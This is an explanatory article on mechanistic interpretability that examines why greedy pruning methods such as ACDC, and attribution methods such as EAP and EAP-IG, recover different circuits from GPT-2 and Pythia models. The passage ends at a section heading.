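# How stable are the circuits that greedy pruning recovers from neural networks?

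## What is a circuit, and what would it mean for one to be stable?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Much of the field concentrates on circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for one behaviour, such as supplying the right name at the end of a sentence. Researchers at first found circuits by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) with an algorithm named ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which removes connections from the network one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. This pruning is greedy because each decision depends on the earlier ones, which the algorithm never revisits. Where several connections can do the same job, the one that remains may depend on the order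 of removal, the example prompts and the settings, so two runs on the same network can produce different circuits.

### From a language model to a graph

The networks here are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. Both kinds of component add their output to the vector they receive instead of replacing it. If the vector x enters an attention layer and the layer's heads together output y, the vector that leaves is x + y. This running sum is called the residual stream. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability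 for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory that every layer can write to and every later layer can read from. At the end, the model converts the final sum into logits, one score for each token that could come next, and turns the logits into probabilities.

Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component is the vector for the original text plus the outputs of all earlier components. A researcher can change one term of that sum and leave the others alone. The model can therefore be treated as a computational graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLP blocks, the input and the output. Each edge connects the output of one node to the input of a later one. Edges run even between distant layers, since whatever a head in layer 1 adds to the stream is still there in layer 12. A circuit is a subset of the edges that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a task.

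GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the model most often studied in the field. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, which makes 158 nodes with the input and the output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges between them: 28,512 from head to head, 3,744 between a head and either an MLP block or the input, 78 among the MLP blocks and the input, and 157 into the output. A head reads the stream in three places, to form its query (what it looks for), its keys (what it compares the query with) and its values (what it copies). The paper counts a separate set of incoming edges for each of the three, and this convention accounts for most of the total. If the three sets are merged, the total falls to 11,611.

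Other conventions change the edge count much more. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) counts 2,041 edges for the same model, which is consistent with all the heads in a layer sharing a single input. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) counts 10,296 possible edges among the 156 heads and MLP blocks. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at every token of the prompt and counts about 590,000 edges on typical test sentences. A circuit with "1% of the edges" therefore has about 20 edges under the smallest of these counts and 5,900 under the largest. This makes percentages from different papers hard to compare, and overlap between two circuits means little unless both come from the same graph.

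### The tasks

Circuit research uses narrow tasks with one clearly right kind of answer. Four of them recur in the work on stability.

| Task | Sample prompt | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from 1517 to 15 | any number from 18 to 99 |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys near the cabinet | are (not "is") |
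| Literal sequence copying | A B C D … A B C | D |

IOI is by far the most studied. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small solves it and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of their sentences. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used the last two tasks to vary the words in the prompt while keeping the task fixed. Their agreement prompts put a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, as in the made-up example above. In literal sequence copying, each letter stands for an arbitrary word. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the same five words again, and the model should repeat the target.

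### Activation patching

To find out whether an edge matters, researchers disturb it and watch the output. They need two matched prompts for this. The clean input elicits the behaviour. From the corrupted input they have removed the information that the behaviour requires, and they keep as much of the rest as they can. For IOI, the corrupted sentence has three unrelated names, so that none repeats and no answer is right. For greater-than, the first year ends in 01, which gives the model no reason to avoid particular endings. For sequence copying, random words take the place of the repeated five. Activation patching then takes three runs:

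1. The model processes the clean input, and the researcher records its output.
2. The model processes the corrupted input, and the researcher stores what every component wrote.
3. The model processes the clean input again, but the edge under test carries its stored value from the corrupted run.

If the output of the third run differs much from that of the first, the edge carried information that distinguishes the two prompts and that the output depends on. Patching a whole component is less precise because it sends the altered value to everything downstream, whereas patching an edge sends it to only one component. Testing a complete circuit means patching every edge outside it with its corrupted value at once, so that the clean signal can reach the output only through the circuit.

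The procedure also works in reverse, by inserting clean values into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions measure different things. Corrupting parts of a clean run shows which parts the model needs to keep the behaviour, while restoring parts of a corrupted run shows which are enough to bring it back.

Replacing an edge's value with the one from a corrupted input is called resample ablation (or interchange ablation). Two common alternatives are zero ablation, which sets the value to zero, and mean ablation, which sets it to its average over a dataset. Zero ablation removes everything the edge carried, including signals that are the same for every prompt and that later components may rely on as a constant. Resample and mean ablation remove only what varies from prompt to prompt, and they keep the network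 closer to its normal states. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling because more interpretability projects had used it. They also cite an argument that both zeros and averages take the network too far from states it could really be in.

The choice of ablation can decide which edges belong to the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, give an example from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so that researchers know the true algorithm in advance. In one such model, a certain edge supplies only the position of each token. Positions are identical in the clean and corrupted prompts, so removing the edge does no harm under resample ablation but breaks the program under zero ablation. ACDC had earlier done poorly on this model with resampling because the answer key listed the edges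 that zero ablation requires. ACDC and two rival methods all scored perfectly against a key drawn up for resampling. The same ambiguity affects IOI, where GPT-2 has to predict a name rather than some other word, and also has to predict the right name. Miller and colleagues advise ablating with zeros to include both parts of the task in the circuit, and with means to include only the second. A circuit is therefore correct only relative to both a set of prompts and an ablation method, so any claim that a circuit changed has to hold the ablation fixed.

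### Measuring a circuit

E is the set of all edges in the graph, C is the set of edges in the circuit, and M is the full model. Faithfulness is how closely the model restricted to C matches M, and researchers measure it in three main ways.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the entire output. With p_M(t) and p_C(t) for the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to token t, it is

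KL(p_M ‖ p_C) = Σ_t p_M(t) · log [ p_M(t) / p_C(t) ],

or in words, the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the full model's own. It is zero when the two outputs agree exactly and grows as they part.

The logit difference uses only two tokens and equals the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. F is its average over the prompts, and a circuit C recovers 100 × F(C) / F(M) percent of the full model M's score. For IOI, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, and their circuit's average was 0.46 lower, so it recovered 87%. Some papers also subtract the score b′ that the model gets on corrupted inputs. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) defines faithfulness as (m − b′) / (b − b′), where b is the model's score on clean inputs and m is the circuit's score. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the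 model on corrupted inputs, and 1 means it does as well as the full model on clean ones.

Accuracy is the simplest, the fraction of prompts on which the circuit's top-ranked token is correct:

Acc(C) = (prompts that C gets right) / (all prompts).

Each metric has a weakness. Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, so an edge that contributes a little to many answers may appear to contribute nothing. The logit difference ignores all but two tokens, and a circuit can score above 100% of the full model's value by leaving out heads that lower the correct name's logit, as some heads in GPT-2 small do. KL divergence penalises any departure from the full model's output in either direction, including departures unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics and trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

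The IOI circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues scored it prompt by prompt and found a wide spread, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The 87% score also depended on what was ablated. Wang and colleagues had ablated heads. With edges ablated instead, at the same token positions, the median score was well above 100%.

A faithful circuit may still be unnecessary or larger than it needs to be. A necessity test ablates C, keeps everything else, and measures Acc(E ∖ C). If accuracy collapses, the model needed the circuit. The simplest measure of minimality is the fraction of the graph that the circuit occupies, |C| / |E|, where smaller is better. Wang and colleagues use a stricter version, in which each component v in the circuit must have some set K of other components whose removal makes v matter, so that |F(C ∖ (K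 ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large.

They devised that version for networks with redundant parts. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either one is enough to produce the answer. Each is perfectly faithful on its own, but neither is necessary, because the model can still produce the answer with the other. Wang and colleagues therefore add a further criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to perform similarly when the same parts are removed from both, so |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| should be small for every subset K of C. Their own circuit failed the hardest test of this criterion, a search for damaging subsets, which found some with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original 3.56.

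### Three meanings of "stable"

A circuit could be called stable if a second run of the method, on fresh prompts of the same kind, returns the same edges. It could also be called stable if the second run returns a circuit that behaves the same, whatever its edges, or if the original circuit still works on inputs unlike those used to find it.

A circuit can be stable in one sense and not in another. In the network with two identical sub-circuits, a method might return C₁ on one run and C₂ on the next, which share no edges but behave identically. Conversely, a method might return the same edges every time from sentences in the active voice, but the circuit might fail on passive ones. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching supports no conclusion about prompts outside the set in use, so stability across prompts always needs a separate test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability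 of Language Models* (2026) reports such tests for IOI, in which circuits extracted from one sentence pattern are scored on patterns that reverse the order of the two names, use a passive construction, or add a third person to the scene.

For the edges themselves the standard measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

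Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no edges in common score 0. If two circuits of 100 edges each share 60, together they contain 100 + 100 − 60 = 140 different edges. The index is then 60/140, or 0.43, even though each circuit shares 60% of its edges with the other. A difference in size also lowers the index. If a circuit of 50 edges lies entirely inside one of 100, the index is only 0.5. Whether a score is high depends on how much overlap chance alone would produce.

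These distinctions matter because researchers write about "the IOI circuit" or "the induction circuit" as if each model and task had exactly one. Bayat Makou and colleagues object to the singular, and to the inference, often made with it, that a model uses two different mechanisms because two circuits differ in their edges. That inference would fail for C₁ and C₂, since the same network yields both on the same task. A researcher who finds that circuits from two kinds of prompt overlap by 0.43 needs to know how much circuits from two runs on the same kind of prompt overlap. If that figure is also about 0.43, the overlap is no evidence that the model treats the two kinds of prompt differently.

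## How does greedy pruning choose between redundant parts?

ACDC decides whether to keep each edge by measuring how much removing it raises the circuit's error, which depends on the edges already removed. When two edges can do the same job, ACDC removes the first one it tests because the other can still do that job. It then keeps the second because removing it would now raise the error.

### The algorithm step by step

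ACDC needs the computational graph G, a set of clean prompts, a corrupted partner for each prompt, and the threshold τ. H is the circuit as it stands at a given moment. D(H) is the KL divergence between the full model's output and H's output, averaged over the prompts, while every edge outside H carries its corrupted value. Conmy and colleagues define the procedure as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store what every component wrote. Set H equal to G, so that D(H) = 0.
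2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
3. Take the next node v, and the next edge that enters it.
4. Remove that edge temporarily, which gives a smaller circuit H′, and compute D(H′).
5. If D(H′) − D(H) < τ, make the removal permanent, so that H′ becomes the new H. Otherwise put the edge back.
6. Test the remaining edges into v in the same way, then move to the next node. Stop when no nodes are left. No edge gets a second test.

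Step 5 depends on the rise in error from a single removal, not on the total error so far. The general version of this rule in the appendix to the same paper has the two terms in the opposite order. That version would delete every edge whose removal increases the error, so it must be a misprint. Bayat Makou and colleagues print a rule that removes an edge if the total D(H′) is below τ. They cannot have applied it literally, because it would keep the final circuit's error below τ, but the circuits they used to choose their thresholds have errors between 0.24 and 0.50, with τ between 0.00025 and 0.0016.

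Working backwards from the output saves a lot of effort. Once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing it receives can reach the output, so every edge into it has an effect of exactly zero and the algorithm removes them all. One decision near the output can therefore determine whether everything upstream of it is kept or removed.

The threshold τ controls how many edges ACDC keeps. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions, whose graph has 1,377 edges. At τ = 0.005 the circuit had 258 edges and a KL divergence of 0.33 from the full model. At τ = 0.095 it had 34 edges and a divergence of 1.2. On the greater-than task, one of their runs on GPT-2 small kept 68 edges, all of them among the 262 in their reconstruction of a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. The run therefore left out about three quarters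 of that circuit. Some of the missing edges probably never mattered, since the reconstruction connects whole groups of components to each other. Others may have had effects below the threshold, or may have been redundant.

### Small errors add up

D(H) starts at zero, and each accepted removal changes it by less than τ. The final error is the sum of these changes, so the rule guarantees only that it is below n × τ after n removals.

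This guarantee is very loose for a large graph. The graph of Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million parameters, has 80,581 edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept 4.3% of them at τ = 0.00025, so ACDC removed about 77,100. The rule would have allowed a total rise of about 19 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). If the full model were certain of the right token, a circuit with a divergence of 19 nats would give that token a probability of a few in a billion. They measured a divergence of 0.29 nats, which in the same situation would correspond to a probability of 75%. The table gives the same calculation for all five of their models, based on the thresholds and circuit sizes they report.

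| Model | Edges in graph | τ | Edges removed (approx.) | Rise the rule allows (nats) | Measured KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 890 | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 10,070 | 6.4 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 77,100 | 19 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 9,070 | 14 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 78,500 | 50 | 0.50 |

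In Pythia-410m, the average removal added about 0.000004 nats of error, roughly a seventieth of what the threshold permits. Most edges carry almost nothing that matters for the task. Some removals may also bring the circuit closer to the full model, offsetting part of the error that others add. The figures come from separate validation prompts, so they are a fair check on the result. But the algorithm doesn't guarantee such a small error, and other models or tasks may give a larger one, so a researcher has to measure the finished circuit to know how faithful it is.

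The total error that τ permits also grows with the size of the graph. If the algorithm removes a similar share of edges from each, the same τ permits about 60 times as much total error in a graph of 80,000 edges as in one of 1,300. Thresholds are therefore not comparable across models, and Bayat Makou and colleagues chose one for each model by trying 11 values and comparing circuit size with error. Moving to the next value up or down changed the size of the circuit by a factor of about two to three.

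### Two edges that do one job

The effect of redundancy is easiest to see in a network with a single choice to make. Suppose that head A writes the number a, head B writes the number b, and a later component reads both and outputs

min(1, a + b).

On clean prompts, a = b = 1, so the output is 1. A removed edge carries 0. The algorithm scores each removal by how much it lowers the output, and τ is 0.01.

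If the algorithm tests A's edge first, the output without that edge is min(1, 0 + 1) = 1. The output is unchanged, so the algorithm removes the edge. Removing B's edge next would reduce the output to min(1, 0 + 0) = 0, so the algorithm keeps it. If the algorithm starts with B instead, it removes B's edge and keeps A's. Each order gives a perfectly faithful circuit with a single edge, and the two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0. With five such heads instead of two, the algorithm would remove the first four edges it tested and keep the fifth.

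One advantage of testing the edges in sequence is that ACDC avoids discarding both. Removing either edge alone from the intact network has no effect, so a method that scored each edge this way and discarded every edge that scored zero would discard both and break the behaviour. ACDC instead tests the second edge after removing the first, when the behaviour depends on it.

Conmy and colleagues built this case into a one-layer transformer with two heads. Its MLP block computed min(1, x + y) in the form 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. ACDC recovered only one of the two inputs. They say the problem has many easy fixes in a toy model, but it is less clear which changes would help most in a real language model.

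### How sampling noise becomes a different circuit

In the example so far, only changing the order could change the result. If the parts are not quite fully redundant, changing the prompts can also change the result, even if the order stays fixed.

Suppose that a is always 1, but b is 0.9 on one prompt in ten and 1 on the rest. The algorithm tests A's edge first. Removing it lowers the output by 0.1 on the weak prompts, where b is 0.9, so the average drop over a very large set of prompts is 0.01, exactly the threshold. A random sample of 100 prompts contains ten weak ones on average, with a standard deviation of three, so samples with eight or twelve are common.

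With eight weak prompts, removing A's edge worsens the metric by an average of 0.008. This is below τ, so pruning removes the edge. B's edge is then necessary, and the circuit consists of B.

With twelve weak prompts, the measured effect of removing A's edge is 0.012, so the algorithm keeps it. The algorithm then tests B's edge. Because a is 1 on every prompt, removing b does not change the output, so the algorithm removes B's edge. The resulting circuit contains only A.

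A difference of four prompts in a hundred changes which head's edge is kept, and the change spreads upstream. If each head depends on ten edges of its own, the first circuit contains B's edge and the ten that feed B, and the second contains A's edge and the ten that feed A. The circuits have 11 edges each and share none, because a single comparison with τ came out differently.

More prompts would make such a switch less likely, because they bring the measured effect closer to its true value. With 10,000 prompts, the standard deviation of the measured effect in this example falls from 0.003 to 0.0003, so only effects very close to τ remain in doubt. But in a graph with tens of thousands of edges, some effects may well lie that close. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their own circuits differ because greedy pruning has to choose among redundant edges, and small differences between the inputs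 can change which edges it keeps.

### What happens when the heads change places

Working from output to input fixes only part of the order in which ACDC visits heads. Heads within a layer run in parallel and their numbering is arbitrary, so ACDC also needs an order for visiting them. Conmy and colleagues treat this order as a setting, and in most of their experiments they went from the highest head number to the lowest. For induction, in which a model continues a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, they went from lowest to highest because this gave better results. They report this as the only case in their work where the order affected the outcome.

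Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested the effect of pruning order directly. They ran ACDC repeatedly on GPT-2 small for the IOI task at τ = 0.00398, a threshold at which Conmy and colleagues had recovered 443 edges. Every run went through the layers from last to first, and they changed only the order of the heads within each layer.

| | Resample ablation | Zero ablation |
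|---|---|---|
| Edges found in every run | 174 | 302 |
| Edges found in at least one run | 608 | 6,951 |
| Average edges per circuit | 353.4 | 2,194.7 |
| Average share of the graph | 1.09% | 6.76% |
| Average accuracy | 90.75% | 87.50% |

Under resample ablation, about half of the average circuit (174 of 353 edges) appeared regardless of the pruning order, and the rest depended at least partly on how the heads were numbered. Under zero ablation, the circuits were six times as large, and only 14% of the average circuit appeared in every run. Because zero ablation also removes constant signals, more edges have an effect above the threshold. More edges may also be redundant, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

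Chen, Jin and colleagues do not give the number of runs with these results. The number matters because each additional run can only shrink the set of edges common to all runs and enlarge the set found at least once. There must have been at least three runs under resample ablation, because an average circuit has about 179 edges outside the common set and the runs together produced 434 such edges. The same reasoning gives at least four for zero ablation. The ratio 174/608, or 0.29, therefore describes the overlap among three or more circuits, not the Jaccard index between two. Any two circuits share at least the 174 common edges, so two of average size have an index of at least 0.33, and it could be much higher.

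The accuracy figure is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the other name, so guessing would score about 50%. The full model scores 100% because the researchers kept only sentences that it gets right. The circuits' average of 90.75% shows that they retain most of the full model's accuracy overall, but not that they all perform equally well. The result establishes that ACDC's output depends on an arbitrary choice, but separate tests are needed to determine whether the different circuits are interchangeable.

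The choice of error measure can make the result depend more on the order of pruning. Conmy and colleagues tried a version of the rule that keeps the circuit's logit difference close to the full model's, which was 4.11 on their IOI prompts. In an early run that pushed the logit difference up, it ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 during pruning. Suppose that removing a helpful head lowers the logit difference by 0.5. The algorithm removes the head if the circuit is at 5.0, because the removal brings it closer to 4.11, but keeps the head if the circuit is at 3.0, because the removal would take it further away. Whether the head is kept then depends on when it is tested, even if no other head could replace it. Conmy and colleagues saw inconsistent results between runs for this reason, which contributed to their preference for KL divergence.

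### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The function min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1 behaves like a logical OR, as one active input is enough. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, generalise the idea and sort the inputs of any component into three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, the component affects the output only if all its inputs are intact. In an OR gate, it keeps its effect as long as one input is intact. In an ADDER gate, every input contributes separately, and each loss reduces the effect. For a component with two inputs, the effects are:

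| Gate | Both inputs clean | One clean, one corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The table shows why the two directions of patching find different edges. Corrupting one input of a clean run moves from the first column of numbers to the second, which changes the effect for AND and ADDER but not for OR. Restoring one input of a corrupted run moves from the last column to the second, which changes the effect for OR and ADDER but not for AND.

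ACDC works in the first direction. It finds every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate, for the reason given in the example of heads A and B. A greedy search can also run in the second direction. It starts with every edge corrupted and restores the clean values one by one, leaving each in place if the output hardly changes. An edge whose restoration does change the output returns to its corrupted value and joins the circuit. This search finds every edge of each OR gate but only one edge of each AND gate, and which one depends on the order. If a is restored first, the output doesn't change because b is still corrupted, so a keeps its clean value. Restoring b then changes the output, and only b joins the circuit. If b were restored first, only a would join.

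Chen, Zhu and colleagues derive from this what the smallest faithful circuit contains: all the edges of the AND and ADDER gates, and any one edge from each OR gate. The instability comes from the free choice of edge in each OR gate. A network with ten independent OR gates of two inputs each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest faithful circuits, and faithfulness and size give no reason to prefer one of them. If the circuit instead has to be necessary, meaning that the model fails without it, it needs every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one from each AND gate, because losing one input already disables an AND gate. The smallest circuit that meets one of these requirements therefore usually lacks edges needed for the other.

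They also propose identifying the gates by comparing the circuits from the two directions. Edges that only the corrupting search finds count as AND, edges that only the restoring search finds count as OR, and edges that both find count as ADDER. The two circuits need about the same number of edges, or many ADDER edges will appear in only one of them and be misclassified. Greedy search can also misclassify edges. If heads A and B form an OR gate, a corrupting search that tests A first keeps only B's edge, and a restoring search keeps both. A's edge would then count as OR and B's as ADDER, even though the two heads play the same role.

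To check the classes, Chen, Zhu and colleagues removed one or two edges at a time from the same receiving component in GPT-2 small on IOI, and repeated this 30 times for each component. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did considerably more damage than removing one. These results match the definitions, and they held for circuits from ACDC and from two methods of other kinds. They show that the sorting is consistent, but not that the network consists of logic gates, because the researchers had already sorted the edges by how the output reacts to interventions.

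In real components, the type of gate depends on the prompts as well as the weights. For example, the function min(1, a + b) is an OR gate when a = b = 1. When a = b = 0.5, it is an ADDER gate, because the output is still 1 but each removal lowers it by 0.5. ACDC would keep one edge in the first case and both in the second. Prompts that produce weaker signals may therefore give a larger circuit even though the network computes the same function.

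### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Researchers found redundancy in language models before anyone automated circuit discovery. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit and found name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads, which they named backup name mover heads, took over much of the copying. As Chen, Jin and colleagues recount, the backups are largely inactive until the main heads are ablated. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described the same kind of compensation after ablating important heads or whole layers, and named it the hydra effect.

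Later work found redundancy even in undamaged models. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Dutta and colleagues examined the language model Llama-2 7B as it reasoned through problems in writing. The study found that several pathways wrote the answer to the residual stream in parallel, each using information from a different part of the text. Chen, Zhu and colleagues likewise report that the OR gates they identified typically connect several backup paths for one function, whereas AND gates often connect paths for different functions that the task requires in combination.

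Dormant backups and active duplicates affect greedy pruning differently. In the earlier example, B becomes a dormant backup if it also reads what A writes and writes 1 minus that amount. Normally, a = 1 and b = 0. If a researcher ablates the whole of head A, B reads a zero and writes 1, so the output stays at 1. Because of this compensation, known as the hydra effect, A looks unimportant even though it normally produces the whole output.

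ACDC removes single edges. When it cuts the edge from A to the output component, B still receives A's clean value through a separate edge and stays inactive. The output falls to 0, so ACDC keeps A's edge. B's edge to the output carries no signal, so ACDC removes it without changing the output. The result is the same whichever edge it tests first. A backup that responds only to the loss of the main head therefore need not make an edge-pruned circuit unstable, though it can badly mislead someone who ablates whole heads. ACDC's choice is arbitrary when the duplicates are active at the same time, like the parallel pathways in Llama-2. Real heads probably don't fit either class exactly, since a backup may contribute a little normally and more after an ablation.

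### What one pass does not guarantee

ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the error by less than τ, and keeps it otherwise. Each result holds only for the prompts and ablation method used, and for the circuit as it stood when the edge was tested. Removing a kept edge from the finished circuit may therefore raise the error by less than τ.

A case with two opposing signals shows why. Such opposition occurs in GPT-2 small, where some heads lower the score of the right name. Suppose a component outputs 1 + a + b, where a = 0.012 and b = −0.009, so its full output is 1.003. Removing an edge sets its signal to 0, and the error is the distance from the full output. The threshold is again 0.01.

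The algorithm tests a first. Without a, the output is 0.991 and the error is 0.012, so the algorithm keeps it. Without b, the output is 1.012 and the error is 0.009, so the algorithm removes b. Removing the edge that carries a as well would now bring the output to 1.000 and reduce the error to 0.003, but the algorithm has already tested that edge and does not go back. The final circuit is therefore larger and less faithful than the one with both edges removed. If the algorithm had started with b, it would have removed both edges. The order changes the result even though the two signals are not redundant, because they partly cancel.

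A second pass over the finished circuit would catch this mistake, but not every mistake of this kind. If a = 0.05 and b = −0.05, removing either edge alone produces an error of 0.05, so the algorithm will keep both however many passes it makes, even though removing them together would produce no error.

A circuit may be much larger than the smallest one that works, even if no single edge or pair of edges can be removed from it. Suppose head A needs ten edges to produce its signal and head B needs one. The circuit through A has 11 edges and the circuit through B has two. If the algorithm tests B's edge first, it removes the smaller circuit and keeps the larger one, and every edge in the larger circuit is then necessary. The size of a greedy circuit is therefore only an upper limit on how many edges the behaviour requires.

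An edge's absence from the circuit proves equally little, because the edge may do nothing, its effect may have fallen just short of τ, or a duplicate may have come later in the order. Testing combinations of edges as well as single ones could help, but Chen, Zhu and colleagues point out that this becomes intractable in general. The graph that Conmy and colleagues used for GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges, which makes about 542 million pairs, and testing every pair would still miss cases where any one of three edges could do the same job.

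## Do other discovery methods choose more consistently?

ACDC's result depends on the order in which it tests edges, because each removal changes the network in which it tests the next edge. Two other kinds of method don't depend on an order. Attribution methods score every edge in the intact model and keep the ones with the highest scores. Mask-learning methods adjust all the edges at once by gradient descent. Duplicates are still a problem for both, but they handle them differently, which affects how much their circuits vary.

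### Edge attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate and named the method edge attribution patching (EAP). The estimate uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when a number inside the model changes slightly. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

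score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂v,

where z_u and z′_u are what u writes on the clean and the corrupted input, and ∂L/∂v is the gradient of a loss L with respect to v's input on the clean run. If L is the negative of the logit difference, the score estimates how far the logit difference would fall if the edge carried its corrupted value. For example, if u's output changes by 2 and the loss rises by 0.3 for each unit of change, the score is 0.6.

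EAP scores all edges together using one run on the corrupted input, one run on the clean input and one backward pass. It averages each edge's score over the prompts, ranks the edges by absolute value and keeps the top k. Ranking by absolute value allows the circuit to include edges that work against the right answer.

EAP has no random step, so the same prompts and the same k always give the same circuit. The cutoff at rank k is still arbitrary, and two edges with nearly equal scores on either side of it may swap places when the prompts change. Such a swap doesn't change which upstream edges are kept, as it can in ACDC, because no edge's score depends on whether another edge is in the circuit.

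EAP's estimates are rough. On a task of completing Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found an R² of only 0.27 between EAP's scores and the true effects of patching. EAP nevertheless matched the circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, but this is weak evidence that its circuits are faithful. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) tested the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. For greater-than, the figure was 51%.

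### What a gradient does with two duplicates

EAP fails on the function min(1, a + b) from the previous section, where a and b are each 1 on clean prompts and 0 when their edge is removed. The output stops rising once the sum reaches 1, and here the sum is 2, so a slight change in a or b has no effect. Both gradients are therefore zero, and both edges score (0 − 1) × 0 = 0. EAP ranks both edges last and drops them, leaving a circuit that outputs 0, whereas ACDC would have kept one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out more generally that a gradient near zero makes the score small however much the activation matters.

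In this example, though, the estimate is exactly right. Corrupting either A's edge or B's edge alone doesn't change the output, so full activation patching from the intact model would also give both edges a score of zero. The problem comes from testing each edge alone while its duplicate still works.

Hanna and colleagues proposed a variant, EAP-IG, that looks at the gradient in more than one place. The letters stand for integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which parts of an input matter. EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupted prompts in m steps and averages the gradients:

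score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(xₖ)/∂v, with xₖ = x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m.

Here x and x′ are the vectors that represent the tokens of the clean and the corrupted prompt. The last blend is the clean prompt, so EAP-IG with one step is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which takes about five times as long as EAP but is still much faster than testing each edge.

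In the example, a blend a fraction α of the way to the clean prompt gives a = b = α and an output of min(1, 2α). The output rises at a rate of 1 with each input until α reaches one half, and is flat after that. The average rate is 0.5, so each edge scores 0.5. With five steps, the rates are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each edge scores 0.4. The two scores are equal either way, so the cut keeps both edges or drops both, unless place k falls between them.

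Sampling noise also has less effect here than it had on ACDC. In the earlier version of the example, b was 0.9 on a few weak prompts, and going from eight to twelve such prompts in a hundred made ACDC keep A instead of B. On a weak prompt the output reaches 1 at α = 1/1.9 = 0.526, so an exact average gives A a score of 0.526 and B a score of 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474. Over a hundred prompts with eight weak ones, the scores are 0.502 and 0.498. With twelve, they are 0.503 and 0.497, a change of about 0.001 in each.

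EAP-IG has its own problem with redundancy, because it divides credit among duplicate edges. Two duplicates score 0.5 each, but twenty score only 0.05 each. If another edge makes a small, separate contribution and scores 0.06, it ranks above all twenty. A cutoff just below that edge removes every duplicate, and the behaviour fails even though keeping any one of them would have preserved it. A cutoff low enough to include the duplicates keeps all twenty when only one is needed.

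Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six of their GPT-2 small tasks, although EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the effects of patching more accurately. Its ranking of all the edges also matched the ranking from true patching less closely than EAP's did. They attribute the faithfulness of its circuits to a better ranking of the few most important edges, roughly the top 50. The example with duplicates may also help explain the result. The true effect of patching a single duplicated edge is zero, so a more accurate estimate of that effect would not help a method find the circuit.

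Averaging over blends also lets EAP-IG use KL divergence as the loss. EAP can't use it because the divergence between the full model and itself is zero. That is its minimum, so the gradient there is zero for every edge, but the gradient at the blended inputs is not zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP-IG can therefore score edges by the same quantity researchers later use to judge the circuit.

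### Learning which edges to keep

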